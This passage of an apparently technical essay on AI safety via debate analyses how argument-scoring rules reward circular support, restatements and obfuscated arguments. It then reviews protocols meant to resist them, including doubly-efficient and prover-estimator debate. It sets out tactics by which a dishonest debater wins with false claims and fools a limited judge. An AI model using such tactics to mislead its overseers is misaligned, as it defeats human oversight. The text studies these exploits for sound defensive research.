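If w1 also supports a3, the load test, DF-QuAD raises a3 to 1 as well, and the false claim that the bridge is safe reaches 0.8125. Repeating the load test could bring the claim close to that score but never to it. The loop also weakens Bob's replies. If he objects that the first worker was on leave that day, with an argument of strength 0.5, w1 falls only to 0.667 and w2 to 0.833. The same objection would return w1 to 0.5 if w2 supported w1 without getting support back.

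Under quadratic energy, arguments gain more strength from larger loops. Three arguments that all support one another reach 0.877, and five reach 0.969. Under PageRank, Alice does better by combining the loop with attacks. If both workers' arguments also contradict both of Bob's utterances, her share rises from 56% to 90%. Bob can bring it down to 50% by contradicting her arguments in return.

### Sets that defend themselves

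Dung's framework has no support arrows, but arguments can defend themselves and one another by attacking their attackers. The simplest case is the earlier pair of claims, that the bridge passed its inspection and that it failed. Each attacks the other, so each is admissible alone.

The two workers' arguments, w1 and w2, can defend each other. Bob objects that the first worker wasn't at the test (o1), which attacks w1, and that the second wasn't either (o2), which attacks w2. Each worker says that the other was there, so w2 attacks o1 and w1 attacks o2. Neither worker's argument is admissible alone, but the set {w1, w2} is, because each member attacks the objection to the other. Bricman and colleagues call such sets "mutually defensive", a phrase they borrow from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

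The set {o1, o2} is admissible for the same reason, so preferred semantics gives two extensions, one for each side. Grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided because each has an attacker. If Alice added an unattacked argument that refutes o1, such as an attendance sheet, then o1 would be out, w1 in, o2 out and w2 in. Grounded semantics therefore rules out circular defence, but it doesn't check whether the attendance sheet exists.

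If an argument must be in every preferred extension to win, a debater can exploit this rule with two incompatible excuses. *Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) contains a four-argument graph that can be read as a debate. Alice claims that a bridge is safe, and Bob cites an inspector's report of a crack. These two arguments attack each other. Alice then says that the inspector never visited the bridge, and also that the inspector visited but misread the gauge. Her two excuses attack each other, and both attack the report. Each of the two preferred extensions contains the safety claim and one of the excuses, so Alice wins even though at least one excuse must be false and both may be. Under grounded semantics, all four arguments would be undecided.

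### Whether agreement is evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether circular support is always a fault. Anyone who keeps asking for reasons must either stop at a belief without one, go on forever or return to an earlier belief. Coherentists think that returning to an earlier belief can be acceptable if the beliefs form a large network and fit together well. Bricman and colleagues consider it a strength that their argument graphs can contain belief systems "recursively supplying their own reason(s) for being".

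Agreement can be strong evidence, even between witnesses who are wrong more often than right. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and two witnesses each independently give the right one 40% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random. If they give the same answer, it is right 80% of the time, because two witnesses who are both wrong rarely pick the same wrong answer.

Critics of coherentism object that a consistent fiction would also pass a test of coherence. A carefully plotted novel fits together better than most people's memories, and two incompatible stories can be equally coherent although at most one is true. Laurence BonJour answered by requiring that beliefs also fit our observations, but critics can reply that this gives observations an authority that doesn't come from coherence. Coherentists can respond that we trust observations only because they have generally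 agreed with one another.

Debate training doesn't require settling this dispute. The two witnesses are convincing because they choose their answers independently, whereas Alice writes both w1 and w2. If she is willing to invent one worker, she can just as easily invent a second who agrees. The reward should therefore follow the critics' view when one debater has written the whole loop. Part of the coherentist view is still useful, because when two of Alice's utterances contradict each other, at least one must be false.

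Alice's arguments may still support her own claims. The load test can pass its strength to the root claim, and Bob can attack the test if it is false. The reward should block support only when it would return an argument's own strength to that argument. In the table, this would mean stopping at the middle column.

### Allowing support in one direction only

According to *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014), the original framework with both attacks and supports made no assumptions about support cycles except under stable semantics. The simplest way to prevent such cycles is to let each argument support only earlier ones, as Cunningham and colleagues did for parliamentary speeches. If w1 comes before w2, then w2 can support w1 but not the reverse. DF-QuAD then gives w1 a strength of 0.75 and leaves w2 at 0.5.

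Alice can get around this by restating w1 in new words after w2. The restatement supports w2, which supports w1, and the graph has no loop. This raises w1 to 0.875. Restating w2 as well raises w1 to 0.9375, and each further restatement halves the remaining distance to 1. The program goes through the same values when it computes the loop, so each restatement has the same effect as one step of that computation.

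A similarity measure could merge the restatements with the originals, which would bring back the loop and let the program drop the later of its arrows. The remedy therefore works only as well as the model that recognises restatements. The remedy also prevents evidence from supporting a conclusion stated later, so debaters would have to state every conclusion before giving their reasons.

Another option is to discount support. Under the direct aggregation semantics of Mossakowski and Neuhaus, the total strength of an argument's attackers is subtracted from that of its supporters, and the result is divided by a damping factor δ and added to the argument's base score. With δ = 4, mutual support raises w1 from 0.5 to 0.667, compared with 0.625 for support in one direction, so the loop adds little. But the damping also weakens honest support, and Alice can overcome it with a larger group of arguments.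 This rule has no upper limit on strength, so four arguments that all support one another each reach a strength of 2, and with five the strengths grow without limit.

### Requiring evidence at the start of every chain

A stricter approach requires every chain of support to begin with accepted evidence. Oren and Norman proposed such a framework in *Semantics for Evidence-Based Argumentation* (2008). *Evidential-Based Higher-Order Set Argumentation Framework* (Tang, 2026) sets out a later version in which a special argument, η, stands for indisputable evidence from the environment. A set S gives evidential support to an argument a if a is η itself, or if some members of S jointly support a and each of them has evidential support from S with a removed.

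Removing argument a from the set breaks the loop. To check w1, we need evidential support for w2 that doesn't use w1. But w1 is w2's only supporter, so both arguments fail. If η supported w1 directly, both would pass.

An attack also counts only if the attacking arguments have evidential support. In the bridge debate, Alice's false statement about the inspection report, a2, would have no effect unless someone accepted it as evidence. That would fix a weakness of Dung's semantics, where a bare denial can decide the debate. But somebody has to decide which statements count as evidence, and that person has much the same power as someone who sets base scores. If every statement that sounds like an observation counts, Alice will phrase her false statements as observations.

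She can also attach the loop to something true but nearly irrelevant. A payroll record may prove that the first worker exists without showing that anyone tested the bridge. If the model that draws the graph marks the record as supporting w1, the whole loop has evidential support. Under DF-QuAD, both workers' arguments would rise to 1 as before, because the requirement only determines which arguments are included in the calculation.

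One numerical rule avoids this amplification. Rago and colleagues describe a semantics by Jedwabny and colleagues that scores an argument by the complete trees of support connecting it to facts. In one version, the strength of a tree is the product of the weights of all its statements. A chain of four statements with weights of 0.5 has a strength of 0.0625, whereas DF-QuAD would give the claim at its end 0.9375. Alice would therefore lose strength by restating an argument to lengthen the chain. But a statement without a complete tree gets no strength, and Rago and colleagues object that information in real debates is almost always incomplete. Bob's report of the crack would have no strength if he couldn't trace it to an accepted fact.

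Tang questions whether missing evidence should count so heavily. The theory of relativity lacked experimental evidence when Einstein first proposed it, but calling it false would have been premature. Tang therefore defines two semantics, which agree on graphs without support loops. The strict one rejects two arguments that support only each other. Under the open one, both can be true, both false or both undecided. The open semantics suits a scientist who can wait for an experiment, but a debate has to end with a reward. Giving the workers' arguments no reward treats them as unproven, which seems fair to an early theory and still gives Alice no reason to invent them.

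### Support as a requirement

In necessary support, which Nouioua and Risch introduced in 2011, an arrow from a to b means that accepting b requires accepting a. The original version covered only graphs without support loops. Alfano and colleagues extend it to graphs with loops by treating every argument in a support loop as defeated, along with everything that depends on it. They compare this to a computer program whose only rule is "a if a", which gives no reason to conclude a.

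The two workers' arguments would both fail, but the rule also rejects harmless loops. Alfano and colleagues describe a restaurant menu that may include white wine only if it includes fish. Fish with white wine is an acceptable menu. If the restaurant adds that fish requires white wine, the rule excludes both from every menu, although serving them together would satisfy both requirements.

An opponent could exploit this. Suppose Bob argues that the load test is valid only if the gauges worked, and that the gauges worked only if the load test is valid. If the graph records both dependencies, the load test is in a loop and therefore defeated, even if it was sound. Cayrol et al. describe a more lenient version in *Structure-Based Semantics of Argumentation Frameworks*, where an argument can require support from at least one member of a set. An argument in a loop can then survive if another member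 of that set supports it from outside the loop. This would protect the load test only if the graph treated the gauges as one of several alternative reasons to believe it.

Necessary support would also teach debaters to leave out their reasons, which an opponent most needs to see. An argument that requires nothing passes automatically, so Alice's bare statement that the bridge passed a load test is safer than the same statement with a reason attached.

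### Adding outside facts

ArgRank's outside facts give some protection. In the PageRank example, adding a fact that contradicts both workers' arguments and is neutral towards Bob's utterances lowers Alice's rating from 0.562 to 0.460, so she loses. If the fact is neutral towards everything, she still wins with 0.548. Alice therefore only has to invent claims that the supplied facts don't address. Whoever supplies the facts can't easily prevent this, since they don't know in advance what she will invent.

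Facts are less effective against circular support under DF-QuAD. A fact of strength 1 that attacks w1 lowers w1's strength to 0.333, but w2 stays at 0.667, above its base score, even though its only supporter, w1, contradicts a known fact.

### When the scores never settle

Some loops don't produce a score. Suppose two arguments with base scores of 1 attack each other under DF-QuAD. Both start at 1, so each reduces the other to 0. In the next round neither has an effective attacker, so both return to 1, and they alternate between 0 and 1 forever. With base scores of 0.99, the strengths eventually settle near 0.497, but a program that stopped after 10 rounds would give both arguments 0.94, and one that stopped after 11 would give both 0.06.

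Loops that include support can behave the same way, as in the earlier example of two arguments that attack themselves and support each other. Mossakowski and Neuhaus examined a rule that combines the h-categorizer with a similar rule for support. If the two arguments have base scores of 0.75 and 0.25, this rule moves both scores to 0.5, then back to 0.75 and 0.25, and so on. The first argument is well ahead after every even round and tied with the second after every odd round.

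Potyka and Kampik and colleagues define the strength as "undefined" in such cases, but a training run must still assign the debaters a reward. Calling the debate a draw would encourage a losing debater to build a loop that never settles. Giving both debaters zero reward removes that incentive, but it punishes Bob for a loop that Alice built.

Keeping the last settled score is better, because an utterance that stops the scores from settling then has no effect. Bob could still exploit this rule by setting up most of a loop, so that Alice's honest reply completes it and doesn't count. With Potyka's smaller update steps, both scores in the DF-QuAD example would settle at 0.5, but scores on other graphs aren't guaranteed to settle.

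Some rules that consider only the strongest attacker and supporter reach stable scores on every graph. One of them, the max Euler-based rule, still raises the two workers' arguments from their base scores of 0.5 to 0.609, so a rule that always reaches stable scores can still reward circular support. Allowing arrows to point only to earlier arguments avoids the problem completely, because no debater can then gain or lose from when the program stops.

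## Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true and neither debater can find the false one. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but have no specific step to object to, so the judge sees no refutation and the graph contains no attack. Such an argument can mislead without repetition or circular support, both of which give a false claim more support than it deserves.

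### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem while testing debate on people (*Debate update*, 2020). The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Whenever dishonest debaters found a trick that worked, the team changed the rules. To stop evasive answers, it made debaters state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. To stop debaters from later changing the meaning of an ambiguous word, it let the opponent question one of their teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. The team found no rule change that stopped obfuscated arguments.

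Its examples concern an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each dishonest argument branches into smaller questions, and at the early branches it is unclear which half contains the mistake, so the only apparent way to find it is to read every step. Honest arguments look much the same, and two of them have about 30 steps each with less than half written out. At the ends of the branches, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities is about 100% against 96%, so a judge often has to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

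Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then split each statement in a similar way. Every round doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one false, so after seven rounds there are 128 statements, each with a less than 1% chance of being false.

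An honest debater could reply that some step must be wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a very large number, is a product of smaller numbers. A fast test shows that it is, without finding those numbers. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could find a factor by repeating the question with different values of X. The dishonest debater likewise says that the proof that the test works must contain a mistake.

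Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to succeed, because a judge might see that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. They are less optimistic about the physics arguments. An expert may distrust an argument because of long experience with similar problems, and it is hard to pass that experience on to a judge one step at a time. They conclude that we can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably reveal a flaw, so the argument must either be short or still hold despite a few mistakes.

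### A hundred girders

Suppose the bridge has 100 girders and is safe only if all of them are sound. Alice makes one claim about each girder, and each claim is 99% credible. Bob knows from a vibration test that one girder is cracked, but the test can't show which.

If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37. DF-QuAD instead treats them as 100 separate supporters and combines their scores using the formula for the chance that at least one is true. The table gives our calculations for a root claim with a base score of 0.5.

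| Credibility of each claim | Chance that all 100 are true, if independent | Root claim under DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 0.366 | 1.000 |
| 95% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| 50% | less than 10⁻³⁰ | 1.000 |

The error arises because an ordinary support arrow doesn't show whether a reason is sufficient alone or works only together with others. If three people each watched the load test, they give three separate reasons to believe it took place, and a fourth witness should strengthen the claim. With the girders, each additional claim is one more thing that could be false. Quadratic energy has the same problem, giving the root claim a strength of 0.99995 when each claim is 99% credible.

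Bob could attack the root claim directly by citing the vibration test, but under DF-QuAD, an attack of strength 0.99 would lower the claim's strength only to 0.505. Further attacks wouldn't help much, because attackers can't outweigh supporters whose combined strength is already almost 1.

Dung's framework can express that Alice needs every one of her claims to hold, even without support arrows. For each girder, the graph contains the argument "this girder is cracked, so the bridge is unsafe", which attacks the root claim. Alice's claim that the girder is sound attacks that argument. The root claim is then in only if all 100 of her claims are in, and it is out if Bob refutes any of them.

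Bob still has to name the cracked girder. With one guess, he finds it one time in 100. Otherwise, Alice produces a sound inspection report for the girder he named, and her argument stands. If each claim about a girder depends on 100 claims about its welds, his chance of guessing the bad weld is one in 10,000.

### Flaws far from the root claim

A flaw can also be too far from the root claim to affect the score much. Under DF-QuAD with base scores of 0.5, each arrow passes on at most half of a change in strength. In a tree-shaped graph, an error five arrows from the root therefore changes the root claim's strength by at most 1/32 of the error's size, or about 3%. At ten arrows, the limit is about 0.1%. Quadratic energy passes on at most about a third of a change per arrow, so the limit at five arrows is less than 0.4%.

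These limits apply when nothing else supports or attacks the arguments along the way. If just one other argument, with a strength of 0.99, supports the same claim as the faulty step, the first arrow passes on only 0.5% of the change instead of 50%. Even if Bob finds and proves the flaw, the root claim's strength may hardly change, and a reward based on that change would give him almost nothing.

Under Dung's semantics, an unanswered attack at the far end of a chain reverses the root claim's label, however long the chain is. A critic who points to a flaw five steps down therefore benefits equally whether the flaw is real or invented.

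### Possible repairs

One repair is to let the graph represent arguments that work only as a group. Nielsen and Parsons extended Dung's framework this way in 2006. As *On the Equivalence between Logic Programming and SETAF* (2024) explains, an attack in their version goes from a set of arguments to a single argument and succeeds only if every member of the set is accepted. *Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework (Preliminary Report)* (2016) gives the example of a criminal trial, where proving guilt may require means, motive, opportunity and evidence together.

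Collective attacks also let Bob use his vibration test without guessing which girder is cracked. Given the test result, if 99 girders are sound, the remaining one must be cracked, so any 99 of Alice's claims jointly attack the last one. No acceptable set can contain all 100 claims. Grounded semantics leaves every claim undecided. Preferred semantics gives 100 extensions, each rejecting the claim about a different girder, so the bridge is not accepted as safe in any of them.

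To build such a graph, someone has to decide which arguments belong together. A model that looks at two arguments at a time can't do this, because "girder 12 is sound" supports "the bridge is safe" whether or not the conclusion also depends on the other girders. Asking the model about every possible group quickly becomes infeasible, because each additional argument doubles the number of groups. Alice also has a reason to present steps that depend on each other as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

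Another repair is to multiply the credibilities of the steps that the conclusion needs, as the rule by Jedwabny and colleagues in the previous section does. This gives 0.37 for the girders instead of 1, but it requires very precise judgments. In the table, the result falls from 0.905 to 0.366 when a judge rates each step at 99% instead of 99.9%, a difference few people can reliably detect. Multiplication also penalises detail. If Alice compressed her case into ten vaguer claims that the judge still rated at 99% each, her score would rise to 0.904.

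Even perfect ratings wouldn't be enough, because multiplication assumes that the steps are independent. If exactly one of the 100 girders is cracked, and each is equally likely to be the cracked one, each claim is 99% credible but the chance that all are true is zero. If all the girders came from one batch of steel that has a 99% chance of being entirely sound and is otherwise entirely cracked, each claim is still 99% credible, but the chance that all are true is 99%. Barnes and Christiano's rules handle this with conditional probabilities. A debater who knows that two claims can't both be true can rate the first 50% likely, and the second 0% likely if the first is true.

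The remaining repair is to accept the objection that some step must be wrong, even though the critic can't say which. The judge then has to decide whether the critic has grounds for the objection. Bob's vibration test is good evidence if it took place, but a dishonest critic could invent the same test for a sound bridge, and Alice couldn't refute it by proving that any particular girder was sound. The judge can't accept every such objection, because that would defeat all long arguments, or reject them all, because obfuscated arguments would then succeed.

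### Writing out every step

Debate theorists have tried to change the rules so that an honest debater doesn't need to solve an impossible problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the first debater to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The second debater then points to one step as mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, the second debater wins. Otherwise, the first does.

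For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgments does not depend on T. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the girder example, Bob would check all 100 girders and name the cracked one.

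The proof assumes that the debaters can predict what a person would say about any step. People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which the first debater states a probability for each judgment. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, several raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

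This version requires the final answer to be fairly insensitive to small errors. If changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, the number of human judgments grows with K². For an argument like Alice's, where 100 nearly certain steps all have to hold, K is about 100, so K² is about 10,000, far more than the number of steps. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would take about 20 million judgments, so the theorem shows how the number of judgments grows but not how many a real debate would need.

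Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding arguments that are too long to write out. In the RSA-2048 example, a complete argument that there is no factor below X would have to rule out every candidate, which no computer could do. But honest arguments can also be too long. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, an AI may reach an answer by a short route that people can't check, while the version they can check is too long for it to produce. Debaters would then have to explore only part of the longer version and could miss a flaw in the rest.

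### Assigning probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate goes back to exploring one part of a long argument, but no longer asks the opponent to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the debaters the prover and the estimator. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
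2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the chosen claim is true.

In each round, the prover's reward is

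weight × g × (m − p),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the probability that the estimator gave the current claim earlier. The number g is 1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To get m, a program draws truth values for the smaller claims from the estimator's new probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0). In the last round, the judge's answer replaces m. The prover also gets a small initial reward that is larger on average the more the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer.

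This penalizes an estimator that contradicts itself. Suppose it gives the bridge a 0.1 probability of being safe, then gives each girder an independent 0.999 probability of being sound. The girder estimates imply that the bridge is safe with probability 0.905. A prover who had called the first estimate too low would earn 0.805 times the weight on average.

Now suppose that one girder is cracked and nobody knows which. The estimator says that the bridge is certainly unsafe, that exactly one girder is cracked, and that each girder is sound with a probability of 0.99. These statements are consistent, so the prover gains nothing on average by challenging them. If it picks a girder at random and calls 0.99 too low, it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the judge finds the girder sound, and loses 0.99 in the one case where the girder is cracked. The estimator therefore defeats the argument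 without finding the crack.

The weight grows each round, whereas in DF-QuAD errors count for less the deeper they are. If the estimator is wrong about the first claim but stays consistent for several rounds, an honest prover can trace the error down to a claim where the estimator or the judge has to reveal it. The larger weight in that round makes up for everything the prover lost earlier.

### What the theorem assumes

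The guarantee is that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum average reward against any estimator, while for any prover that often lies, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward below that minimum. If the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

Both halves assume that the debate ends in questions the judge answers correctly. The half about honest provers also assumes that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim it raises, and that its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. The estimator protects against lies without these two extra assumptions.

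If the bridge is safe only when all 100 girders are sound, ρ is 100, because one wrong claim is enough to make the conclusion wrong, and it could be any of the 100. If the bridge is safe as long as at least 75 girders are sound, at least 26 claims have to be wrong before the conclusion is, so ρ is 100/26, or about 3.8. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among studies of a drug. If two thirds of the studies find that it works, a quarter of those have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4.

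The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of 3, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100. The protocol is therefore little use for arguments in which every step matters, and a prover who relies on such an argument will lose on average even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form a program can check, and reserve this kind of debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

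The proven upper bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten claims and has 91 digits for 100. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training would find it. The original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who then joined the project found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

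Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are equally long and fragile. Rejecting both kinds is safe but means giving up on the honest arguments.

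### Fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the betting with a simpler protocol. The first debater splits a claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The second debater then has two options. They can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and they win if a calculation confirms this. Otherwise, they pick one of the smaller claims to continue with at random, with more important claims more likely to be chosen. The second debater therefore has to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which claims are false.

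The measure of sensitivity is the same number ρ. If the first debater is lying, the random choice in each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false claim, so a debate with d rounds has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing the lie. With three rounds, that is at least one debate in 64 when ρ is 4 and one in a million when ρ is 100. Li and colleagues prove that, for every question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average, and only if the estimator adapts to the prover.

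They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. This limit is a problem for long arguments that depend on every step. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar limit without a second debater. In one version of their method, a person can check just a few random judgments if the conclusion would hold even with a small share of all the judgments wrong. Otherwise, the person has to check every judgment. They suggest making arguments less sensitive to wrong judgments by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, which helps with random mistakes but not with mistakes that most people make.

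There is still little evidence on whether language models can learn any of this. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as provers and estimators on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% for the smallest model, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 0.5.

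Guan and Hou attribute the failures to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, rather than to the models' size. Their experiment can't establish this because its models were so weak. It also used only shallow debates, trained the estimator on labels from stronger models instead of the protocol's reward, and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

### Probabilities as base scores

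An argument graph could store the estimator's probability for each step as that step's base score. This would settle who should set the base scores, which is one of the harder questions about gradual semantics. The opponent would set them, and would lose reward if the prover could show they were wrong.

If an honest estimator rates each girder claim at 0.99, DF-QuAD would wrongly turn those ratings into near certainty that the bridge is safe. Because it treats the claims as if any one were enough, it in effect assigns Alice's argument a ρ of 1, the lowest possible value, when the correct value is 100. An estimator rewarded according to this score would have to report that sound girders are cracked to avoid losing.

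A rule that accounts for which steps the conclusion needs would do better, but a base score is only one number per argument. The estimator's statement that exactly one girder is cracked is about all the girders together, so individual scores can't express it. Storing a probability for every combination takes 1,023 numbers for ten steps and over 10³⁰ for 100.

For stable arguments, the individual scores alone give a useful limit on the chance that the conclusion is wrong. If the bridge needs only 75 of its 100 girders to be sound and each claim is 99% credible, the chance that it is unsafe is at most 3.8 × 0.01, or about 4%, however the cracks are related. A program could calculate this limit from the base scores and the number of girders needed. If the bridge needs all 100 girders, the limit is 100%, so the scores are consistent with a bridge that is certain to be unsafe.
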